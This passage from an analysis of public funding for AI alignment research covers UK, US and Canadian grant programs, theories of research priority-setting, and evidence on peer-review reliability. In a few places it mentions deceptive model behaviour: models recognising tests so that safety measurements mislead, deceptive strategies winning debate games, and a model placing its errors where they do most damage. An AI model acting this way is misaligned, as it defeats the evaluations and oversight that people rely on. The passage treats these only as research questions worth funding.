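The research sponsor becomes involved again at this stage, typically through a monthly call. If a team cannot finish, a formal review follows, and the funder may end the grant or ask for part of the money back. AISI recommended project lengths of four to six months for projects it paid for directly and six to 24 months for the fund as a whole. The grant agreement also ends if the lead researcher moves to another university, even if the project is going well.

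When a project ends, the Alignment Project's team reads a final report and checks whether the researchers achieved all the agreed outcomes. This is a sensible check on public spending but a weak test of scientific value, because researchers could meet every milestone without teaching the field anything, or miss a target because they discovered it was impossible. The team also belongs to the organization that chose the projects, so it has some interest in finding that they were chosen well.

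Researchers own what they invent, and the fund receives a worldwide, royalty-free license to use it. These terms resemble Bush's patent policy more than Kilgore's, although the fund may also pass its license on to others. AISI said restrictions on publishing would depend on the project and its funder.

The rules do little directly to relieve the shortage of alignment researchers. AISI refused to pay for training because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already. Most PhD students could not lead a project, since the lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host institution, but the fund would pay them to work on one for the length of the project. It also welcomed people from other fields, which may add researchers faster than training new ones from scratch.

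AISI also runs smaller funds. Its £5 million Challenge Fund opened in March 2025. It covers AI security more broadly and awards grants of up to £200,000 through a similar two-stage procedure. AISI says the fund is for research that would not happen without the money, much as Guest and colleagues advise. Another program chose 20 projects on risks that arise as AI spreads through finance, health care and infrastructure.

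### The second round that did not open

When the government announced the awards in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer. This plan was still on the fund's website in March. By mid-August AISI's *The Alignment Project* said applications were closed and AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. AISI had announced no second round by early December.

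Meanwhile, the fund had lost people who ran it. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and other members of its alignment team left to start a nonprofit with researchers from Timaeus, an alignment theory group. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that they launched it in June 2026 because, in their words, "alignment is not on track". The nonprofit, first called Sequent and now Resolution, plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

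AISI gives no reason on its website for letting the second round lapse, and Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons. The managers' departure could explain the lapse, since the dates fit and a procedure that relies so heavily on expert sponsors would be hard to repeat without them. But budget pressure or a change of priorities could explain it equally well.

Whatever the reason, the episode shows how much control an agency can have over a fund's total. AISI needed no vote in Parliament to let the program lapse. A researcher who had spent the spring preparing a proposal, or turned down another job in the hope of a grant, had no recourse. Officials need some freedom to cancel a round, since running a poor one could waste more money. But people also need some confidence that there will be money next year if they are to change careers to join the field.

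### The United States: a grant program, a plan and a testing center

In 2023, NSF opened a competition called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with a planned $20 million from NSF and two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The program sought ways to establish with high confidence that "learning-enabled" systems, meaning those that rely on machine learning, are safe. Its scope was wider than alignment, because a self-driving car, for example, can be unsafe without pursuing the wrong goal.

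As is usual at NSF, outside researchers reviewed the proposals and NSF staff made the awards. The first awards, in late 2023, totaled $10.9 million, and the last deadline for proposals was in January 2024. Alignment researchers can still apply to NSF's general computer science programs, but their proposals compete there with work on databases and computer graphics, and the reviewers may know little about alignment. Ending a dedicated program therefore changes NSF's priorities even if its total budget stays the same.

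In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a technology program on AI interpretability, control and robustness. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military, was to lead it in collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Control, in the sense of stopping a system that attempts harm, is also the Alignment Project's first research goal. Robustness here means resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail.

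The president used the plan to set priorities and left the other decisions open. A White House plan cannot appropriate money, so the agencies had to fund the work from budgets that Congress controls. DARPA's program managers would normally define the detailed problems and choose the teams. This arrangement suits work with a clear military use, such as protecting a model from sabotage. It may be less suited to questions that mainly interest the public, such as whether a commercial chatbot misleads its users.

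CAISI, the third body in the plan, mostly tests models and has not been a major source of grants. The Commerce Department created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. A bill in Congress would give it a firmer legal basis.

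CAISI is the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with labs to examine their models. It looks especially for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It also evaluates foreign models and helps develop voluntary standards.

CAISI influences alignment research even without a grant budget. If it settles on a way to measure whether a model resists human control, researchers elsewhere will have a reason to use it. Its agreements with labs also let it examine models before release, which is access that NSF cannot give a professor. But the agreements are voluntary and a lab can withdraw, so CAISI has to keep the cooperation of the companies it tests.

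Most recent federal money for AI research is for purposes other than alignment. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promised $5 billion from NSF, NASA and other agencies for using AI in science. At the same hearing, members of Congress asked him about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, and he said he did not know the details (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). An alignment fund could face similar delays, because researchers cannot use appropriated money until an agency releases it.

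### Canada's research program at CIFAR

Canada has separated its research program from the government departments around it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years. The research program is a core part of this government institute, but CIFAR, a charity that receives federal, provincial and private money, leads it "independently", according to Davidson.

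The CIFAR arrangement is the closest existing one to what Bush wanted, since the government supplies money and a broad purpose while an organization outside the civil service handles the science. An important difference from Bush's plan is that CIFAR depends on renewed government support, so ministers who dislike its choices can cut its budget at the next renewal without dismissing anybody.

The program can also contribute to larger funding competitions. Its contribution to the Alignment Project allowed Canadian researchers such as Bei Jiang to go through AISI's review, so Canada did not have to recruit a second set of scarce experts. In return, Canada accepted priorities that British officials had written. That seems a good arrangement for a small funder, as long as it keeps some money for questions the larger partner ignores.

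### Who makes each decision

The table shows who normally makes each decision, though others can influence it. The DARPA row applies the agency's usual practice to the work in the AI Action Plan.

| Fund | Total | Priorities | Projects | Stopping | Judging results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | UK ministers and AISI, plus partners' pledges | AISI staff | AISI staff shortlist, a panel recommends, a Selection Board decides | The funder, after a formal review | Alignment Project team |
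| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF, within its appropriation, plus philanthropic partners | NSF staff, with the partners | Outside reviewers advise, NSF staff decide | NSF staff | NSF staff |
| DARPA work under the AI Action Plan | DARPA, within its appropriation | White House names the topics, program managers define the problems | Program managers | Program managers and DARPA's leadership | Program managers and DARPA's leadership |
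| Canadian program at CIFAR | Canadian government | CIFAR | CIFAR, or AISI's process for joint grants | CIFAR | CIFAR |

Legislators appear only in the first column, in a background role, and neither Congress nor Parliament chose an alignment project in any of these funds. The last column is more worrying because each organization judges the results of research it selected. Auditors and legislative committees can examine any of the four organizations, but none has a permanent outside evaluator that reports on whether its grants made AI systems safer.

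### Public money beside private money

Any estimate of alignment spending depends heavily on what counts. The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million, at roughly $1.35 to the pound) includes private money. Excluding OpenAI's contribution leaves at most £21.4 million from governments, and the true figure is lower because Anthropic, Microsoft and several foundations also took part. Adding the whole £5 million Challenge Fund gives an upper limit of about $36 million in government funding for AISI's two main recent programs.

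A wider count would include Canada's C$50 million and the £59 million that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside for Safeguarded AI, a program on mathematical guarantees of safety. The public total would then be roughly $150 million over periods of up to five years, or perhaps $45 million a year. That is on the high side because much of the Canadian money goes to other kinds of AI safety, though it excludes research by government staff. The total would rise sharply if most of the additional £120 million for AISI went to alignment, but AISI also has to test models for other dangers.

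One philanthropic grant is larger than the public total, even broadly counted. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, promised Resolution $160 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The foundation's chief executive called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", Pirate Wires reported in *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Another nonprofit, FAR.AI, reported more than $30 million in commitments for 2025, mostly from philanthropy, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. If Resolution spends its grant over three years and FAR.AI spends its commitments over two, these two organizations alone receive about $50 million to $70 million a year.

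Company spending is harder to estimate because frontier labs do not report alignment as a separate cost. Resolution's budget offers a rough guide. If its $108 million supports an average of 40 people for three years, each costs about $900,000 a year, including computing. At that rate, a few hundred alignment researchers across the leading labs would cost several hundred million dollars a year. Both the headcount and the cost per person are guesses, so the total could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Company grants to outsiders are often much smaller. In August 2026, for example, the AI company Thinking Machines offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its own service.

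On these figures, governments provide somewhat less than philanthropy and perhaps a tenth to a fifth of what companies spend. A public fund of this size is too small to steer the whole field by outspending others, but it can matter a great deal for neglected questions. If all £27 million went to the first 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000, which may pay for most of the work being done on such a question.

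The public share is small more because of priorities than a lack of money. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI between 2026 and 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The Alignment Project's total funding, including private contributions, is less than 2 percent of that.

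## Setting priorities among research questions

Officials can influence how a fund's money is split among questions in several ways before anyone applies. They can give each field its own budget, as Kilgore's subcommittee proposed for the divisions of a national foundation. They can issue a targeted call, which sets aside a sum for one topic. Or they can put all the money in a single pot and publish a list of questions that interest them, as AISI did for the Alignment Project. With a single pot, the amount each question gets depends on who applies and how well they do, so a question that few people work on may get nothing even if officials think it matters most.

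### Free choice or planning

The best-known case for planning research is *The Social Function of Science* (1939), by the crystallographer J. D. Bernal. He thought scientists had less freedom than they believed, because most worked on whatever industry, the military or a university would pay for. As a result, they duplicated one another's work and neglected unprofitable needs such as food and health. Bernal wanted scientists to organize, plan research around human needs and revise the plans as results came in. He pointed to the Soviet Union as a country already doing so.

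The chemist Michael Polanyi made the classic argument for letting scientists set their own priorities in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He imagined a group of people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. Dividing the pieces among them would help little, because few of the pieces in each share would fit together. A foreman couldn't plan the work either, since nobody knows which piece will fit next until the previous one is in place. But if the helpers work in sight of one another, Polanyi argued, somebody will always spot the next opening sooner than a person working alone would. Scientists work in sight of one another by publishing. Polanyi compared this to Adam Smith's invisible hand and concluded that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill".

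He also thought that planners could not foresee which discoveries would be useful. He recalled that in January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell discussed the theory of relativity on BBC radio and neither could think of a practical use for it, although the United States dropped the first atomic bombs that August.

Neither Bernal's nor Polanyi's strongest claim has held up well. In 1948 the Soviet authorities suppressed modern genetics in favor of the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and Bernal defended them. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development directed scientists to work on radar and penicillin without causing the standstill Polanyi predicted. Polanyi could answer that those projects mostly applied existing science. Alignment has a practical goal but lacks much of the basic science it needs, so each man's argument applies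 to part of it.

Polanyi's argument also depends on scientists seeing each other's results, because they can't coordinate themselves otherwise. *The Republic of Science* warns that isolated scientists would soon run out of worthwhile problems. Alignment research only partly meets this condition. Frontier labs publish some of their alignment work and keep some private, so other researchers choose problems without knowing everything that has already been found.

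Another reason for some planning, according to UK AISI, is that the most useful alignment project often depends on what other people are doing, and the connections between projects are hard to see. It says researchers therefore drift toward problems that are elegant in theory or easy to test, and neglect others that the whole effort needs. This account is plausible, though UK AISI itself coordinates alignment research.

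### Weinberg's criteria and Kitcher's citizens

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, looked for a way to compare whole scientific fields. In "Criteria for Scientific Choice" (1963), he separated internal criteria, which specialists can judge, from external ones. The internal criteria are whether a field is ready for rapid progress and whether its researchers are competent. The external criteria are its value to technology and to society, and its scientific merit, by which he meant how much it helps neighboring sciences.

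Weinberg put more weight on the external criteria, because specialists tend to take the worth of their own field for granted. When he scored five fields, molecular biology did well on almost every criterion. High-energy physics had excellent people but did poorly on the external criteria, since its results helped few other sciences and met few practical needs.

His idea of scientific merit is also useful within alignment. Research on test awareness, for example, affects nearly every other result in the field, because a model that recognizes tests can make any safety measurement misleading. A method that improves one chatbot's answers may work well, but other researchers may learn much less from it.

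Weinberg's criteria do not specify who should judge the value of research to society. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher answered this by imagining a group of citizens who represent the range of views in a society. Scientists first explain to them what each line of research might achieve. The citizens then listen to one another's needs, revise their own wishes and agree on which outcomes matter most. Scientists estimate how likely each line of research is to produce those outcomes, and the citizens choose how to divide the money. Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" if its actual agenda matches the one these citizens would choose.

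Kitcher offered his imaginary discussion as a standard for judging real agendas. He did not propose an opinion poll, because he thought that a vote among people who knew little about the options would produce a poor agenda. The standard is hard to apply because nobody can observe the discussion, so anyone can claim that ideal citizens would agree with them. These citizens also depend heavily on the experts who teach them, and in alignment the experts disagree about basic probabilities, and some of them work for the companies whose products are under study. Still, Kitcher separates two jobs that arguments over research priorities often confuse, by having citizens decide what matters and scientists estimate what will work.

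### What the Haldane principle protects

British law separates politics from science at a different point. The Haldane principle is named after Richard Haldane, who chaired a committee on the organization of government in 1918. The *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* defines it as the principle that decisions on "individual research proposals" are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, and mentions peer review only as an example of such an evaluation. This definition is much narrower than the rule people often take the principle to be, that researchers, not politicians, should decide how to spend research money.

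Naomi Weir, of the Campaign for Science and Engineering, lists this definition among the changes made between the preceding review and the final Act. When a minister gives money or instructions to UK Research and Innovation for its research councils, the minister must "have regard to" the principle, which means considering it but not necessarily following it. The minister must also consider the agency's advice on how to allocate funds, and a reasonable balance between the councils and Research England, which funds universities.

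The principle therefore offers little protection to scientists who want to set priorities. It would not stop a minister from telling the research councils to spend £50 million on alignment, though it would be relevant if the minister tried to choose which professors to fund. This part of the Act also doesn't cover AISI's own grants, because AISI is part of a government department and doesn't need to send its money through the research councils.

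### What it costs to move scientists

Choosing a priority achieves little if nobody is willing to work on it. Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) estimates how much money it takes to change what scientists study, using calls for proposals on specific topics from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research.

According to the American Council on Science and Health, Myers used NIH grant data from 2002 to 2009 to compare the topic of each funding call with the earlier work of scientists who might apply. A typical award was $2 million to $3 million over four years, and about one application in five succeeded. Myers looked at how the decision to apply depended on the money offered and on how close the call was to a scientist's work. From this he could estimate how much more money it would take to attract scientists whose work was further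 from the topic. His model also allowed for competition, since a call that offers more money is less attractive if it draws many rivals.

The price was high. The most concrete estimate is in the abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called "a qualitatively small difference", took four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year. These figures imply a baseline of roughly $330,000 a year.

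Targeted calls may still be worth the money. In the draft, Myers judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal. In the published version, he found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which might more than make up for the extra cost.

If the same ratio held in alignment, a grant of £150,000 a year would have to rise to £600,000 to attract someone from a slightly different topic. The true ratio is probably lower for theorists, who don't have laboratory equipment and staff to convert, and AI systems can now help newcomers learn a field faster than was possible in 2009. But the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* reports that scientists responded much more to calls close to their existing work, and this basic finding is likely to carry over to alignment. A fund can save money by rewriting an alignment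 problem in the language of another field, so that it is closer to the work researchers there already do.

### How AISI chooses alignment questions

AISI's alignment team tries to set its research priorities by starting from a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a highly capable model, so the team sketches what one would have to contain and looks for the gaps. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau describes the approach as a guide to both the team's own research and its funding.

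One of the team's sketches concerns debate, a training method in which AI systems argue with each other and honest answers are supposed to win. A developer relying on debate would need to show that honesty is the winning strategy. Theorists have found debate games in which it isn't, because defending an honest answer can take far more computation than defending a deceptive one. This is a problem in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a task requires, so AISI can offer it to complexity theorists who have never worked on alignment.

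Another gap is that learning theory normally treats the errors a system makes after training as random. It can guarantee that the system answers correctly in all but a small fraction of cases, but a capable model might choose those cases so that its few wrong answers do the most damage. UK AISI thinks there are enough well-defined problems like these to occupy ten times as many alignment theorists as the field has now.

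The choice of sketch matters because a different one would expose different gaps. The team started with honesty, reasoning that many routes to large-scale harm involve deception and that honest systems could help with the rest of alignment research. It also prefers mathematical guarantees supported by experiments, since experiments on today's models may reveal little about later ones. These are scientific judgments, and reasonable people in the field disagree with them.

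The Alignment Project said its list of research questions deliberately favored areas that the safety community "currently underrates". It also acknowledged that some topics, such as debate, had more detail because AISI's staff or collaborators had worked on them. It told applicants not to read the extra detail as a sign of importance, and it accepted proposals on other questions. But it is easier to write a proposal for a detailed problem than for a vague one, so this past work probably affected who applied.

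Seven outside advisers guide the fund's focus. Two of them, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, endorsed the fund and praised its interest in provable guarantees. Their support is valuable, but advisers who already like the agenda are not the best placed to find its mistakes.

Politics has a larger role at the level of the whole institute. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* prioritizes risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially those that the most advanced models make worse. It also favors solutions that a government-backed body is best placed to provide. AISI says it has adjusted its program in response to government and international priorities and to changes in AI. It also says it can't publish all its research objectives because some are sensitive, so outsiders can't fully check how it weighs one risk against another.

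### What experts agree on

Researchers outside AISI have tried to set priorities together. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an April 2025 conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries. Eight academics drafted the document, and participants commented on it over several rounds. It sorts technical safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release.

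Few of the participants worked for frontier labs. Of the roughly 110 people the document names, nine listed Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or Meta as their employer, and two more listed Microsoft Research. None of these eleven was on the drafting committee. The listed employers understate the labs' ties somewhat, since Zico Kolter, listed under Carnegie Mellon University, had joined OpenAI's board the year before. The labs also had some influence through their published research agendas. The document drew on those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, along with AISI's and several by academics.

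The consensus is good evidence that people from rival countries and companies recognize the same broad problems. Agreement is easier to reach on a list that includes everyone's field, but this one doesn't rank the problems, so it is little help in dividing a budget.

*Expert Survey* does rank areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025 its organizers invited 515 researchers to rate technical areas, and 53 did so. Most of the people invited had written a paper that the organizers used as an example of one of the 105 areas. Each respondent chose the areas they knew, rated about five on average, and said how far they agreed with two statements on a five-point scale:

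- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk that AI causes more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The organizers multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25. Predicting which new abilities will emerge in larger models came first with 21.25, ahead of tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and tests for deception. Most of the leading areas involved testing or monitoring, and general theory of machine learning came last.

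The exact order means little, because only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", that area would have fallen to sixth. The organizers describe the results as directional. They excluded 29 areas that had too few ratings, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Those topics are missing because of who answered, so their absence is not evidence that experts consider them unimportant.

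The survey is more informative about where experts agree. Sixteen people rated research on detecting hidden abilities in models, and their ratings had an average variance of only 0.29, or a typical spread of about half a point. Opinions differed most about building AI systems whose safety can be verified mathematically. Twelve people rated that area, with a variance of 2.80 and a typical spread of about 1.7 points, so some must have thought it very promising and others nearly hopeless. Britain's Safeguarded AI program funds research of this kind, which puts it on one side of a dispute that an average score would hide.

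The published results don't show how many respondents worked for frontier labs. The survey was anonymous, and ten people skipped the questions about their background. Of the 43 who answered, about half were academics and over a quarter were industry researchers, a category that also includes people at other companies. The number from frontier labs could be from zero to about twenty. Only one respondent gave government as their main employer.

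A deeper weakness is that most people rated their own specialties. The organizers acknowledge that this could bias the results, and Weinberg would have expected it. If researchers who study AI agents rate their own field highly and theorists rate theirs more harshly, the ranking may reflect each group's temperament as much as the promise of its research.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which ran the survey, nevertheless cited it in advice to the US government on its national plan for AI research, along with the institute's reports on infrastructure and AI agents. At NSF's request, the National Academies convened specialists for two days in April 2026 to identify research priorities in AI security (*Securing AI Systems*, 2026).

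AISI's agenda and the survey set different priorities. Debate ranked 32nd of the survey's 76 areas, and the mathematical verification of AI systems ranked 54th. AISI might still be right to favor theory, because the survey asked about measurable progress within two years, which puts slow work at a disadvantage. It also didn't ask who else was likely to fund the work.

### Where the next dollar should go

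A fund should spend its next dollar where the expected benefit is highest, after discounting work that others would pay for anyway. In simplified form:

*value added = chance of success × value of success × chance that nobody else would do the work*

Suppose a fund has $10 million to spend and three topics it could support. The first is monitoring AI agents at work, which companies need in order to sell the agents. The second is test awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. The third is the theory of debate, which probably won't produce a usable result but could matter enormously if it did. The numbers below are invented, and success in monitoring is assigned 100 points.

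| Topic | Chance of success | Value of success | Expected value | Chance others would do it anyway | Value the fund adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring agents | 60% | 100 | 60 | 85% | 9 |
| Test awareness | 40% | 90 | 36 | 40% | 21.6 |
| Debate theory | 10% | 300 | 30 | 10% | 27 |

If company funding is ignored, monitoring ranks clearly first of the three research areas and debate theory ranks last. Taking that funding into account reverses the order because public funding for monitoring would mostly save companies money, even though monitoring is still the best research of the three.

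Philanthropy can change the order again. If the large grant to Resolution, Irving's nonprofit, raised the chance that someone else would do the debate work from 10 to 50 percent, the value of spending public money on it would fall to 15, and test awareness would rank first.

The rule applies to the next dollar, so priorities also change as a fund spends. Suppose debate theory ranks first, and the initial $10 million pays for the strongest theorists available. If a second $10 million there would achieve only half as much, it would add 13.5 points, less than funding test awareness research would add. A sensible fund will therefore usually support several topics, even if it has a clear favorite.

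Estimating what others would do is the hardest part. Companies' publications, job advertisements and grants give some indication. Thinking Machines, for example, offers its credits for safety research on models that anyone can download, the kind it releases. Labs also know their own plans, but they have reasons to slant what they tell a public funder. If a company would do the same work two years later, public money brings the results two years sooner. That is worth little if the danger is decades away, but it could be extremely valuable if the dangerous period is as short as in Gan's model.

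Company funding might also disappear. Chen asks how likely frontier labs are to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years, and one person he consulted guessed that the chance was above 10 percent. Suppose it is 15 percent, and that after such a crash the chance of anyone else doing the monitoring work would be only 30 percent. The value of public money for monitoring would rise from 9 to about 14, but it would still rank last. Officials can run this sort of check quickly to see which guesses are worth arguing about.

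The survey's score has no such discount, so a fund that simply followed the ranking could easily pay for work that labs were about to do. The score multiplies importance by tractability, which resembles the "expected value" column, but the organizers asked people how strongly they agreed with statements, not for probabilities or amounts. Cost also matters. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, from the AI security company Irregular, lists the most important areas separately from the most cost-effective ones. The cost-effective list is mostly shared tools and procedures, while many of the most important problems need governments or large institutions and are among the hardest to tackle.

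### Which priorities are for scientists and which are for the public

Scientists should estimate the chance of success, because they know which methods have failed and which problems depend on solving others. They should give each estimate as a range, and if they disagree widely, a fund should take that disagreement into account instead of just averaging their estimates. Agency staff are usually better placed to estimate what companies and foundations will pay for, since that requires following budgets and talking to other funders. Both kinds of estimate can be wrong, but evidence can improve them.

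The value of successful research is partly a public choice. Scientists can say what a result would prevent, but not how much a society should care about a small chance of disaster compared with harm that is already happening. *Expert Survey* settled that question in advance by counting only harms above 100 deaths or $10 billion. The threshold suits research on catastrophes, but a fund that adopted it would exclude many smaller harms that voters might care about more. For this reason, *Expert Survey* suggests involving the public in future work.

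Other choices of this kind include how much to spend on protecting people in other countries, how to weigh the next five years against the next fifty, and how many failed projects taxpayers should tolerate for one great success. These choices don't require an understanding of complexity theory, and elected officials have the best claim to make them, whether they give an agency general goals or write topics into a bill.

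In practice the two kinds of judgment are easy to confuse because they can have the same effect on a ranking. Suppose debate theory's value of success falls from 300 to 150, or its chance of success falls from 10 percent to 5. Either way, the value the fund adds drops from 27 to 13.5, and test awareness moves ahead. Theorists should make the final decision if the chance fell because a promising proof had collapsed, but those who answer to the public should make it if the value fell because people would rather reduce the harms they can already see. The fund should publish the two estimates separately, because readers can't tell from a final score alone which one changed.

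## Choosing projects by peer review

Peer review allocates more than 95 percent of academic medical research money, according to a literature review cited in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026). Public alignment grants are too recent to show how well peer review works for them, so the evidence has to come from other fields, mainly medical research at NIH.

### From application to funding cutoff

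*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Danielle Li, 2013) describes how NIH awards the R01, its standard grant for a biomedical laboratory, which then averaged $1.7 million over three to five years. NIH staff send each application to one of about 180 standing panels, each with its own theme, and to one of NIH's institutes, which holds the money. A panel has 15 to 30 "permanent" members, who serve four years, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. It meets three times a year and considers 40 to 80 applications each time.

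1. Up to three reviewers, mostly permanent members, read an application and score its significance, innovation, approach, investigator and research environment.
2. The panel rejects the weakest third to half of the applications without discussing them.
3. The first reviewers present each remaining application, and the whole panel discusses it.
4. All members vote anonymously. In the years Li studied, the scale ran from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst).
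5. Staff average the votes and convert the result to a percentile by comparing it with the panel's other scores that year. A low percentile is good.
6. The institute funds applications in order of percentile until its money runs out. The worst percentile it funds is the payline.

Suppose a panel scores 180 applications in a year and the payline falls at the tenth percentile, so about 18 are funded. The application in 17th place gets its full budget and the one in 20th place gets nothing, even if their average scores were 1.8 and 1.9.

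Everyone on the panel votes, but the first few readers have the most influence. Their scores determine whether the panel discusses an application, and many panels expected members to give a reason for voting outside the range those readers had set. Agency officials can depart from the panel's ranking, though at NIH they rarely do.

The procedure is slow. A panel typically met four months after the application arrived, and the money took another four to six months.

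### Do better scores lead to better research?

Li and another economist, Leila Agha, tested this in 2015 with more than 130,000 grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. They left out rejected applications because a grant itself helps a scientist publish, so comparing winners with losers would partly measure the effect of the money. They compared grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, past grants and institution.

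*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports Li and Agha's finding that a peer-review score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 19 percent fewer high-impact papers and 14 percent fewer follow-on patents. Li and Agha had already adjusted for the applicants' records, so the panels must have learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from a résumé.

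Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that many of those grants had scores too poor to be funded today. They reanalyzed the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better and found that scores explained less than 1 percent of the variation in output, a correlation of about 0.09. If one grant came from the more-cited half and another from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score only about 54 percent of the time. Grants at the second percentile or better did have noticeably higher output, but even among those with a perfect percentile of zero, 17 percent produced no citations.

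The two results are compatible. A panel can separate strong proposals from weak ones and still be unable to rank the strong ones, and restricting a study to the top fifth of scores shrinks the correlation for purely statistical reasons. If scores and output followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.09 within the top fifth would correspond to about 0.19 among all applicants. The conversion is rough because citations are extremely unevenly distributed. Citations are also an imperfect measure of scientific value, so the panels may have judged value better than they predicted citations.

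### How much reviewers agree

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied NIH's review procedure and collected scores and written critiques of 25 applications from 43 reviewers. They found no agreement among the reviewers about the applications' quality or about how to turn a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

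Discussion made reviewers on the same panel agree more, but it didn't bring different panels into agreement. Slides by two of the same researchers (Carnes and Pier, 2017, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*) report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Reviewers started at 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels reached 0.67, but agreement between panels was -0.05, slightly below chance.

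These results look worse than they would in an ordinary competition, because all 25 applications had eventually won NIH funding and the reviewers were trying to tell good proposals from very good ones. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) shows that a sample of similar proposals will often produce an agreement score of zero even when reviewers agree reasonably well across the full range of proposals.

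Hesselberg and colleagues provide a better estimate for a whole competition, based on 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application typically received raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for "good", three of the funders would have needed eight, nine and 14 reviewers per application.

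Replacing unusually harsh or generous reviewers would not reduce disagreement much. Hesselberg and colleagues traced only 3 percent of the variation in disagreement to reviewers' stable habits. Most of the variation was particular to an application or had no identifiable source. Reviewers chosen for expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

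Low agreement among reviewers also complicates any plan to replace them with AI. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) points out that low agreement limits how closely any other method can match peer review. To judge an AI reviewer, a fund would therefore have to compare the AI's scores with the results of the research, which take years to appear.

### What a panel's accuracy is worth

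A formula links the accuracy of scores to the quality of the research a fund supports. If each proposal's true quality and its score are measured in standard deviations from the average applicant, and the two are jointly normal with correlation *r*, a proposal with score *s* has an expected quality of *r* × *s*.

Now suppose the fund supports a share α of proposals, namely those that score above a cutoff *z*. To find the average winning score, integrate *s* × φ(*s*) from *z* upward, where φ is the normal density, and divide by α. The derivative of φ(*s*) is -*s* × φ(*s*), so the integral is simply φ(*z*). Multiplying by *r* converts the average winning score to average quality:

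*average quality of funded projects = r × φ(z) / α*

At a success rate of 7.5 percent, roughly that of the Alignment Project, the cutoff *z* is 1.44 and φ(*z*) is 0.142, so funded projects would average about 1.89*r* standard deviations above the applicant mean. If the correlation *r* is 0.19, the rough NIH figure, that average is 0.36 standard deviations, or about the 64th percentile of applicants. If *r* is 0.45, it is 0.85 standard deviations, or the 80th percentile. Projects chosen at random would average the 50th percentile.

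Accuracy matters more when money is scarce. A fund that supports a fifth of its applicants gains 1.40*r*, and one that supports half gains 0.80*r*. By the same arithmetic, the stage of a competition that rejects the largest share of proposals deserves the most care. In the Alignment Project, staff cut about 800 proposals to 101 after a quick reading, which gained about 1.64 times the accuracy of that reading. The panel then chose 60, which gained at most 0.65 times the accuracy of its own review.

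Adding reviewers would raise *r* only slightly. If a single review has a reliability of 0.26, the average of four has a reliability of 0.58 and the average of eight has 0.74. Since *r* rises with the square root of reliability, going from four reviewers to eight raises it by about 12 percent, which would take the NIH figure from 0.19 to 0.21. Averaging reduces random disagreement among reviewers, but not the mistakes they all share or the uncertainty about which experiment will work.

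### Experts who know more and favor their own field

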